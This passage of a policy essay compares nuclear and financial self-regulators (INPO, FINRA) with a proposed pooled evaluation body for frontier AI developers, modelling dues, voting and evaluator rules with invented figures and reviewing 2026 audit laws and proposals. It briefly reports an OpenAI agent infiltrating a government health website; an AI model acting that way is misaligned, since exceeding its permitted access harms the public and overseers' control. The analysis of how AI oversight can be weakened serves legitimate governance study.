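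The pool gives each operator a reason to worry about the others, but probably not enough of one to explain why they pay for INPO. INPO's budget comes to about $1.16 million a year for each of the 95 reactors. To save that much through the pool alone, INPO would have to reduce the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident by 1.16 percentage points. That chance may never have been as high as 1.16%, since no accident has required money from the pool. Three Mile Island, the most expensive accident so far, led to about $71 million in payments, all from ordinary insurance.

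Operators must therefore expect other benefits. If the accident also led to restrictions that cost every reactor another $200 million, INPO would need to reduce the risk by only 0.39 points to be worth its cost. A well-run plant also spends less time shut down, so its owner can sell more electricity. As in the chemical industry, safety work is easier to pay for when the company that does it gets much of the benefit.

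The pool also has a limit that protects the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares this limit with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. Critics call this a subsidy, and it weakens operators' reasons to prevent the worst accidents.

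AI developers have no such pool. If a Meta model caused a disaster, nothing would require xAI to help pay for the damage. xAI's reputation might suffer, but it could also win Meta's customers.

### The regulator behind INPO

INPO works closely with the NRC while trying not to look like part of it. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and its staff may observe evaluations if the utility agrees. INPO tells utilities to report any violations it finds, and if they don't, it makes sure the NRC finds out. A board that INPO supports also accredits training programmes, which helps the utilities satisfy a federal training rule.

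An arrangement like this can make a regulator lazy. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a watchdog group's attack on the NRC, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, so the complaint was at least exaggerated. Still, a regulator that relies on INPO's judgement may lose the ability to tell when INPO is wrong.

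### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island extraordinary and regards self-regulation as a surprising success. As his title suggests, each operator depends on the others not to have an accident. INPO has long explained its authority the same way. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, it says the industry gave it real authority because it recognized that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

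It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members, but every utility joined INPO, so no such comparison is possible. The NRC also changed after 1979, and utilities had their own reasons to run plants better. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, credits the utilities' safety culture and a strong independent regulator as well as INPO. Even Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities most of the credit.

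INPO appears to apply a demanding standard, which gives it more to discuss with chief executives than if it gave nearly every station top marks. Place said in January 2026 that just under 70% of the stations INPO monitors were in the category that needs the least attention. The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because INPO counts whole stations and includes some abroad.

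### Operators that didn't compete

When nuclear operators founded INPO, most of them did not compete for customers, and this is their most important difference from AI developers. A typical utility was the only supplier of electricity in its area, and state regulators set its prices, so it lost no sales by telling another utility how to stop a pump from failing. An AI developer that explains how it fixed a safeguard may help a rival release a better product.

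Some American utilities now compete, and INPO reports that they still share operating experience. This suggests that a habit of sharing can survive some competition. But these utilities formed the habit before they became rivals, and customers don't choose electricity based on a plant's maintenance practices. The utilities also keep data about power markets to themselves.

Companies designing new kinds of reactors are more like AI developers, because they compete for investors as well as customers and their designs are valuable secrets. Place discussed them in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Many take part in INPO's programme for suppliers, but INPO has had little communication with others, especially those designing very small reactors. It is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some developers so that it can talk to them at all. INPO has decades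 of experience and an excellent reputation in the industry, so its difficulty in engaging these companies suggests that a new AI body would struggle too.

### FINRA: competitors with a duty to join

Brokerages compete with one another, but the law requires most of them to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). They cannot switch to a more lenient association because FINRA is the only one of its kind registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) notes in its account of a lawsuit.

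FINRA funds its work mainly through member fees, which depend on each firm's revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. Its by-laws require its board to have more public governors than industry governors, although member firms elect some of the industry governors. Brokerages thus have less formal control over FINRA than utilities have over INPO.

FINRA is also much less dependent on any one member. It supervised about 3,400 brokerages, according to a somewhat dated count in InvestmentNews' *Judge lets Finra proceed with enforcement action against broker*. If members paid equally, losing one would cost FINRA about 0.03% of its budget, compared with 20% for a body with five members.

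FINRA writes rules of conduct and checks that brokerages follow them. It also sets the examinations people must pass to become brokers, and refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the SEC. It can fine, suspend or expel brokerages. Unlike INPO, it publishes its disciplinary actions. In April 2026, for example, it disciplined a brokerage whose staff had used personal email for business. The brokerage had failed to find out whether they had stopped, and hundreds of messages went unreviewed (FINRA, 2026).

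FINRA can operate publicly because brokerages must keep records of their trades and messages, which its examiners can check against the rules. INPO relies on operators to volunteer their mistakes, so it promises secrecy. A pooled evaluation body for AI would want to both check records and collect voluntary warnings, but developers that expected a public fine would probably volunteer fewer.

The SEC can cancel or change FINRA's rules, and a brokerage that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

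### Complaints about FINRA

FINRA's critics think it is too slow and has too much power. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, the owner of a brokerage in North Carolina. FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose more than $70,000 in penalties. The SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a second round took another two. The Alliance is an advocacy group that wants courts to end FINRA's enforcement powers, so it has reason to choose a case that makes FINRA look bad, but ten years is a long time to settle a penalty of this size.

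It also complains that SEC commissioners know nothing about most of FINRA's ongoing investigations. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, considers the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC reviews a record that FINRA's own process produced.

Others have criticised FINRA for missing serious wrongdoing, most famously Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage for years, but he ran the fraud through an advisory business that FINRA did not supervise. An AI safety body could fail in a similar way if it carefully tested the models that developers sell but had no authority over those they use only internally.

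### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the brokerage Alpine Securities had misused customers' money and charged them unreasonable fees. FINRA fined it $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion, as Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports. FINRA then accused Alpine of breaking a cease-and-desist order 35,000 times, according to Public Citizen's *DC Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to FINRA by Broker-Dealer*, and started a faster proceeding to expel it.

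Alpine argued that FINRA was unconstitutional whether a court classified it as private or as part of the government. If it was private, Alpine said, it exercised government power with too little government supervision. If it was part of the government, the president should have a say in who runs it.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory. FINRA could continue its case but could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for seeking review had passed. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a brokerage that has to close may not be able to reopen if the SEC later disagrees. The judges reasoned that, because the law requires membership, expulsion amounts to a "flat legal prohibition on trading securities", as quoted in the National Law Review. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine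 Together*, one of the three judges would have struck down FINRA's enforcement activities altogether.

The Supreme Court declined to take Alpine's case against FINRA in June 2025, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body, subordinate to the SEC, and that the president has no constitutional authority to supervise it. She also held that Alpine must take its argument that it is entitled to a jury trial directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyer said it would appeal. FINRA has meanwhile changed its rules so that it cannot expel any member without an SEC review.

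Other challenges to FINRA continue. An appeals court in Ohio ruled against a broker, Eric Smith, because he had not first raised his constitutional objections with the SEC. But most of the judges thought the SEC had probably violated his right to a jury trial, according to his lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (*NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA*, 2026). In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a case on FINRA's power to impose fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026). FINRA has won most of these disputes so far, but its powers are less secure than its long history might suggest.

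The *Alpine* decision poses little risk to a voluntary AI body, because a developer that it expelled could still sell its models. But if Congress made membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, expulsion would keep the developer's new models off the market, and courts might well require a government agency to review the expulsion first. If that review took four years, as the SEC's review of Black's first appeal did, developers would release several generations of models before the expulsion could take effect.

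### Which of these supports do AI developers have?

| Support | INPO | FINRA | Voluntary AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to join | No direct legal duty, but every US nuclear utility belongs | Yes, for most brokerages that deal with the public | None |
| Shared liability | Strong: a mutual insurer and a pool of up to about $158 million per reactor | Weak: brokerages pay into a separate fund for customers of failed firms | None |
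| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs, suspension | Public fines, suspension, and expulsion after SEC review | Probably loss of membership at most |
| Public regulator | The NRC can close a plant | The SEC can change rules and overturn penalties | No US agency with a legal power to stop a release |
| Rivalry among members | Weak at the start, stronger now in some areas | Strong | Strong |
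| Ease of measuring safety | Good for daily operation, poor for rare disasters | Good for offences that leave records, poor for hidden fraud | Poor: a test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere |

The nuclear operators that formed INPO had little reason to compete and a strong reason to care about one another's accidents. FINRA's member brokerages have strong reasons to compete, but they can't leave without giving up their business. AI developers compete as hard as brokerages do, but they have no duty to join a shared body and don't share liability as nuclear operators do. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be organized like FINRA, but without a law that keeps its members in.

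The table leaves out a few things in the developers' favour. There are few enough developers for their chief executives to meet, and six companies' leaders have put their names to the White House accord. A disaster would probably hurt the whole industry's reputation, much as Three Mile Island hurt the nuclear industry's. The companies can also lend engineers to a shared body, as utilities do. But INPO had similar advantages before March 1987, and its warnings at Peach Bottom were still not enough.

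### What two survivors can prove

INPO and FINRA show that an industry can pay for a demanding inspector for decades. Their survival alone doesn't reveal which of their supports made this possible, and nobody has compared them with similar bodies that failed.

Surviving industry bodies alone can't show whether having a government regulator behind them helped them last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers find ten old bodies and eight have a regulator. If industries originally founded 100 such bodies and 80 had a regulator, then 10% survived with one (8 of 80) and 10% without one (2 of 20), so the regulator made no difference. If only 20 of the 100 had one, then 40% survived with a regulator (8 of 20) and 2.5% without one (2 of 80), so the regulator probably mattered a great deal.

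A body can also last without succeeding. Responsible Care has lasted for decades among competing chemical companies, although researchers found no sign that it reduced pollution. A body may last because it demands very little. SEMATECH and the old stock exchanges changed a good deal as their members' interests and markets changed, so a body may last under the same name but with a different purpose.

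Events within a single case are better evidence than the fact that a body has survived. At Peach Bottom, INPO had warned the utility for more than two years before the NRC ordered the reactors shut down. That supports the view that a private inspector needs a regulator's backing. But the managers resisted INPO's criticism for months after the order, so even a regulator may not change minds quickly. One plant is also a small sample. The new reactor companies will provide another test. If they come to share their mistakes with INPO while competing for investors and customers, that will be better evidence of how AI developers might behave than anything the old monopolies did.

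## Which rules would reduce these failures, and what would they cost?

INPO and FINRA depend on laws and shared liabilities that AI developers don't have. Developers could still improve a shared safety body by changing its rules on dues, votes, evaluators and membership. But a rule that reduces one failure often makes another worse.

Suppose five frontier developers, A to E, set up a pooled evaluation body with a yearly budget of 100. Of their combined revenue, A earns 40%, B 30%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. (The body and all the figures in its examples are invented.)

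### Equal or proportional dues

If the five have a combined revenue of 10,000, they could split the budget in either of these ways:

| Member | Revenue | Equal dues | Share of revenue | Proportional dues | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 40 | 1% |
| B | 3,000 | 20 | 0.7% | 30 | 1% |
| C | 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% | 15 | 1% |
| D | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10 | 1% |
| E | 500 | 20 | 4% | 5 | 1% |

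Equal dues take eight times as large a share of E's revenue as of A's, so E has a good reason to stay out and free-ride. Proportional dues weaken that reason and can also help members agree. Suppose a new test costs 50 and is worth a total of 60 to the members, divided in proportion to their revenue. It is worth 9 to C, 6 to D and 3 to E. If each member pays 10, those three vote against it and it fails. With proportional dues, every member gets back a fifth more than it pays, so all five vote for it.

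But this makes the control problem worse, because the body now depends on A for 40% of its budget instead of 20%, and its staff have more reason to avoid upsetting A. A ceiling on dues, like SEMATECH's, would reduce that dependence but shift costs back to smaller members. If no member may pay more than 25, C's dues rise from 15 to 25, the same as A's.

Revenue is also hard to define for a company like Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. The members would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, and a company could move sales between divisions. Dues based on computing power would apply to a developer that trains very large models before it has many customers. But they would discourage safety tests that use a lot of computing power unless the rules exempted those tests, and they could reveal how much training a rival is planning.

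### Deposits, exit fees and members' privileges

A could still threaten to leave, and take its annual dues of 40 with it, whenever it disliked a test. The body could deter this by making each member deposit two years' dues on joining and forfeit the deposit if it left early. A would then lose 80 by leaving, which would cover its dues for two years while the body looked for other funding.

Multi-year deposits let the body hire people and sign contracts for longer than a year, but they only partly solve the horizon problem. Although a member may stay longer to avoid the exit fee, it will still vote against a ten-year facility if it expects to leave after four years.

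A deposit can also deter cheating. In the earlier example, two developers agreed not to release untested models. When the game had a 50% chance of ending each period, breaking the agreement was worth 11.6 and keeping it was worth 10.9. If a developer that broke it also lost a deposit of 1, breaking it would be worth only 10.6, less than keeping it. When one developer hoped for a permanent lead, breaking the agreement was worth 64 and keeping it was worth 60, so the deposit would have to be more than 4. No realistic deposit would deter a developer that expected to dominate the whole economy.

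Large deposits can increase free-riding by keeping companies out. E would have to tie up 10, and if it pays 20% a year for capital, this would cost it 2 a year on top of its dues of 5. Letting new members build up their deposits gradually would help, although they could then leave in the early years without forfeiting much. Penalties for releasing an untested model would also increase the antitrust risk.

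The body could instead attract companies by reserving some benefits for members, such as quick access to the test facility. It should reserve only benefits whose loss would harm nothing but the outsider's business. Warnings about dangerous jailbreaks should therefore go to outsiders too, since withholding them could harm the public. A seal of approval for all members would encourage companies to join in name only, so the seal should depend on test results.

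### Rights that members can sell

Tradable delivery rights like those at Dakota Growers address the horizon problem more directly. *New Generation Cooperatives and Cooperative Theory* (Harris, Stefanson and Fulton, 1996) describes dozens of cooperatives in North Dakota and Minnesota whose members buy such rights as shares before the plant opens. Each share also requires the member to deliver a fixed amount of a crop. A farmer who grows too little has to buy the rest elsewhere, although the contracts make allowances for events such as crop failure.

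Members' shares usually raise 30–50% of the capital, and loans or non-voting shares provide the rest. Dakota Growers raised $12 million from members' shares for its $40 million pasta plant. Farmers can't use such a plant without investing in it, which reduces free-riding. Members still have one vote each, however many shares they own.

These cooperatives are harder to join. A founding member of Dakota Growers had to buy at least 1,500 shares, which cost $5,850. Harris and colleagues report that some cooperatives made special arrangements for newcomers. A cheese cooperative, for example, let young dairy farmers buy shares at the original price and pay over five years.

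A shared test facility could sell its time in a similar way. Suppose the pooled body sells 100 yearly slots, which members can resell. If C expected to leave after four years, it would be more willing to pay for a ten-year facility because it could resell its 15 slots.

A pasta plant can use wheat from any farmer, but a safety body needs to test each developer's own models. If C could sell its slots and release its next model untested, the body would have failed at its main job. Members should therefore be allowed to sell their slots but still be required to have their own models tested. The body would also have to limit how many slots each member could own, or A might buy enough to keep newcomers waiting.

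### Who can pass or block a motion

Suppose the five members pay proportional dues and have to decide how to vote. In this table, a group can block a motion if the remaining voters are too few to pass it.

| Voting rule | Smallest groups that can pass a motion | Smallest groups that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each; three needed | Any three members | Any three members |
| Votes by dues; more than 50 of 100 needed | A+B, A+C, A+D+E, B+C+D | A+B, A+C, A+D, B+C+D, B+C+E |
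| Votes by dues, capped at 25 each; more than 40 of 80 needed | A+B, A+C+D, A+C+E, B+C+D, B+C+E | A+B, A+C, B+C, A+D+E, B+D+E |
| Majority by dues and at least three members | Any three except B+C+E, B+D+E and C+D+E | A+B, A+C, A+D, or any three |
| Board with one seat for each member and six independent directors; six votes needed | Any six directors | Any six directors |

If each member has one vote, C, D and E can decide how to spend all of the 100 while paying only 30 of it. Suppose they propose a project that costs 10 and is worth 2 to each of them and nothing to A or B. They pay 3 between them and get 6, so they approve it even though its total value of 6 is less than its cost of 10.

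Weighting votes by dues prevents this, since C, D and E together have only 30 votes. But A and B, the largest contributors, can now do the same thing to the smaller members. They might approve a project that costs 10 and is worth 4.5 to A, 3.5 to B and nothing to the others. A pays 4 and B pays 3, so each gains 0.5 while the group as a whole loses 2.

Voting power also doesn't match dues very closely. B pays twice as much as C, but they have equal power because either can pass a motion with A, and passing one without A takes B, C and D together.

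Capping each member at 25 votes gives A and B equal weight and stops A and C from passing a motion together, but A and B still can. Requiring at least three members as well as a majority by dues stops any pair from passing a motion alone. This second rule also causes more deadlock, because it lets C, D and E block A and B, which they could not do when votes were weighted by dues alone. Members may also have to spend more time lobbying one another.

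### An independent majority

On a board with six independent directors and one from each of the five members, the members cannot pass a motion by themselves, but they may still find it easy to weaken a test. If all five want to weaken it, they need only one independent vote. If each independent director has a 20% chance of agreeing and they decide separately, the motion has a 74% chance of passing.

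The body could also require at least four of the six independent directors to approve any change to a test, which would reduce the chance of weakening it to about 2%. This protects the public from the members' control much better than a bare majority does. However, the directors' decisions will be less independent if A nominated them all or they all hope to work for a developer later.

An independent board cannot make members pay for tests they dislike. Members could set the total budget for three years at a time, with votes weighted by dues, while the independent directors decided which tests to run. Those directors might know too little about AI to choose good tests, so they would need advice from the developers' engineers, which would give members another chance to lobby.

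### Assigning evaluators and publishing results

The Gujarat experiment suggests that random assignment and central payment can make auditors more honest. In the pooled body, an evaluator's pay would no longer depend on pleasing A. Suppose three evaluators are qualified to test A's models and one is unusually strict. If the body chooses among the three at random each year, A has a 70% chance of getting the strict evaluator at least once in three years.

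Reassigning evaluators frequently would lose expertise, because an evaluator who has spent a year inside a company knows better where to look for problems. Assignments of two or three years would preserve more of that knowledge. A specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in monitoring, so the body would need a separate list of evaluators for each specialty. Members would have less influence over individual assignments, but they might lobby harder over who got onto the lists.

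Fixed publication rules would remove another opportunity for influence. The body could publish a summary within 30 days of every scheduled test, whatever the result. It would decide in advance what developers could remove, such as instructions for an attack, and would mark each removal. It would have to report every attempt at a test, not just the last, or a developer could repeat the test until it passed by luck.

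Developers may volunteer less information if everything they tell the body becomes public. The body could largely avoid this by applying the publication rule only to scheduled tests and keeping voluntary warnings confidential. It might also need to delay a report while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, but the rules should set a maximum delay.

### Open membership

The pooled body could admit any developer that meets published criteria and accepts its tests. This would reduce the antitrust risk and make it harder for founders to exclude competitors. It would also bring in members with more varied interests, which makes the portfolio problem worse. Some companies with poor safety records might join to improve their reputations.

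The body could limit disagreement by having all members fund a small set of common tests and letting interested members pay for additional work. For instance, closed developers could share the cost of research on weight theft without charging developers that publish their weights. Founders should not be able to change the admission criteria just after a new competitor qualifies.

### The developer that refuses to join

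None of these rules can bind a developer that stays out. Suppose a sixth developer, F, refuses to join, and each of the six has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster without outside testing of its models, or 0.2% with good outside testing. If the body tests A to E well, their combined risk falls from about 5% to 1%. F still adds 1%, so it accounts for half of the remaining risk.

Members can put some pressure on F. Amodei argues in his November essay that responsible companies can start a "Race to the Top". When people tell him they joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He thinks rivals become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This could affect a developer that has signed nothing, but only if it needs those candidates and they care about safety.

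Large cloud providers could also refuse to sell F computing power until it joins. If the providers were members of the body and agreed to do this together, F could probably bring an antitrust claim. A government can require F to take part without relying on rivals to punish it.

### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will see redacted summaries.

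The auditor will check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain topics, including the security of model weights and risks from internal use. But as Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains, the framework describes how the developer defines the thresholds for catastrophic risk. The audits could therefore have the same weakness as Responsible Care's, because a company might pass with thresholds that are too lenient. The developer also still chooses the auditor.

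The bill Illinois lawmakers passed allowed penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI currently takes in that much revenue in about half an hour, so the fine may matter less than the risk that the attorney general will read an embarrassing report.

California has taken the opposite approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September, but neither requires developers to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes what they do:

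- AB 1405 requires anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register by 1 January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They must keep their records for at least ten years, and the state can remove them from the register for breaking the rules.
- SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as independent verification organisations. They must show expertise in AI risk and, once they have the status, report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

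SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to have an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. He also asked for expert advice, due by 16 November, on placing these organisations inside frontier developers.

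The two states' laws could work well together, with Illinois requiring audits and California helping to exclude unqualified or compromised auditors. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told lawmakers that California's rules might add to a confusing mix of standards, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might make this worse by accrediting auditors under its own rules.

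### Proposals in Congress

No prominent bill in Congress deals only with independent verification, but several broader proposals would require outside audits or tests. The Great American AI Act, introduced in June, would order audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. It would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The freeze might cover Illinois's law, so the federal audits could replace the state ones.

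The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release so that the agency could test them directly. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would then generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the review.

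Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework goes much further. It would require AI companies to hold a public charter, renewable every ten years, and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Charter fees would pay for the authority that manages the tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that she has not yet introduced the framework as a bill and that it doesn't define an AI company.

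Any of these rules would be hard to pass into law. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but this is short of the two-thirds majority needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

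### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei has proposed five elements for a federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives the details:

- Developers would assess risks before training models or using them internally, as well as before releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models.
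- Evaluators with access like an employee's would work inside each company.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
- The authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Regulators could extend the waiting period, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they obeyed the law. Amodei argues that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary promises, according to InfoCom.

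These rules would bind F as well as the five members, and stop a developer from gaining a lead by skipping a test its rivals had taken. But whoever wrote the thresholds and licensed the testers would have considerable power, so developers would have reason to lobby them.

Anthropic's own lobbying shows why the details of these rules matter. In October it proposed a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the bill would also have allowed developers to pay the salaries of their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but said this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He predicted that the company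 would keep opposing strong laws, but said it could easily prove him wrong.

Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argued that they would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If they are right, the power to block a model will do little good when tests miss the danger.

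### Australia's planned regulator

Australia's plan would require every frontier developer operating there to allow independent evaluation of its models. Developers would also have to report incidents quickly, secure and assess their models, publish their safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not set a start date or decided which companies the rules will cover.

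Australia is also considering a way to encourage companies to admit mistakes. After an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health website, a review of the incident recommended exploring limits on how officials could use information that companies disclosed. A parliamentary committee wanted such limits for voluntary disclosures, to encourage early reports. The government accepted the review's recommendation but did not mention these limits when it announced the regulator. The limits could help a regulator learn about more flaws, as long as a company could not escape all punishment by reporting its own misconduct.

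### Cost, small developers and the supply of testers

Jeremy Kudon, who heads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). Illinois exempts companies with up to $500 million in revenue, which removes much of this objection. The cost will be proportionally highest for companies just above that threshold. If an audit cost $10 million, it would take 2% of such a company's revenue and only 0.02% of OpenAI's.

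A revenue threshold can also exempt a dangerous developer that has few customers. In June, Anthropic suggested rules that would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Officials would review the thresholds every year and eventually base them on what models can do. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory that had not yet begun selling its models, but giving officials discretion over the thresholds would invite lobbying, as it does with any discretionary threshold.

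Auditors may not be ready either. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Accountants can check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but they may not be able to tell whether those procedures would reveal a dangerous model.

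Public testers need enough staff too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory federal testing that would let developers release their models if the government missed a deadline. Such a requirement works only if the agency has the capacity to finish testing on time. But the Institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

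Suppose six developers each release five models a year, and a government team needs 60 days to test one. A team can test six a year, so the agency needs five teams to test all 30 models. If Congress pays for only two teams, they test 12 models, and the other 18 go on sale untested when the deadline passes.

### Comparing three overall choices

Using the same invented figures, the yearly chance of a disaster under each arrangement is roughly as follows:

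| Arrangement | Who gets tested | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No outside tests | Nobody | 6% |
| Improved industry body with strict tests | A to E | 2% |
| Industry body whose members have weakened the tests, so that each still has a 0.5% risk | A to E | 3.5% |
| Industry body under a regulator that keeps the tests strict | All six | 1.2% |
| Direct public testing with five teams | All six | 1.2% |
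| Direct public testing with two teams | 12 of 30 models | 4.1% |

Two public teams do worse than an industry body with weakened tests, because they leave so many models untested. The ranking would reverse if the industry body weakened its tests further, or if the public teams tested the most dangerous models first. A government that cannot fund enough testers should therefore let them choose which models to test, and should not allow automatic release of the most dangerous ones.

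Developers could start an improved industry body now. It could collect warnings, develop common tests and use its members' experts. Independent directors and fixed publication rules would make it more trustworthy, but the members could still refuse to fund it, and F could still ignore it.

Putting the industry body under a regulator would solve the problem of F if the law required every frontier developer to take part. Industry would pay most of the cost and provide much of the expertise. The regulator would need enough experts of its own to notice when the industry had weakened a test. It would also need to hear appeals quickly, because the products in dispute may be out of date within a year. FINRA's disputes take too long to be a good model for this.

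If the government tests models itself, the members no longer control the tests, and testers can have access to classified information. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government testing. But the government would have to compete with developers for staff, and political leaders might press testers to approve a favoured company's model.

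For most tests, I would choose an industry body overseen by a regulator, because it can use developers' knowledge without letting them decide who takes part. I would leave tests of whether models can help with biological and other weapons to the government, even if it could afford only a few teams. Both choices need a law. Until one passes, developers could at least give the independent directors control over tests and let them publish the name of any frontier developer that refuses to take part.
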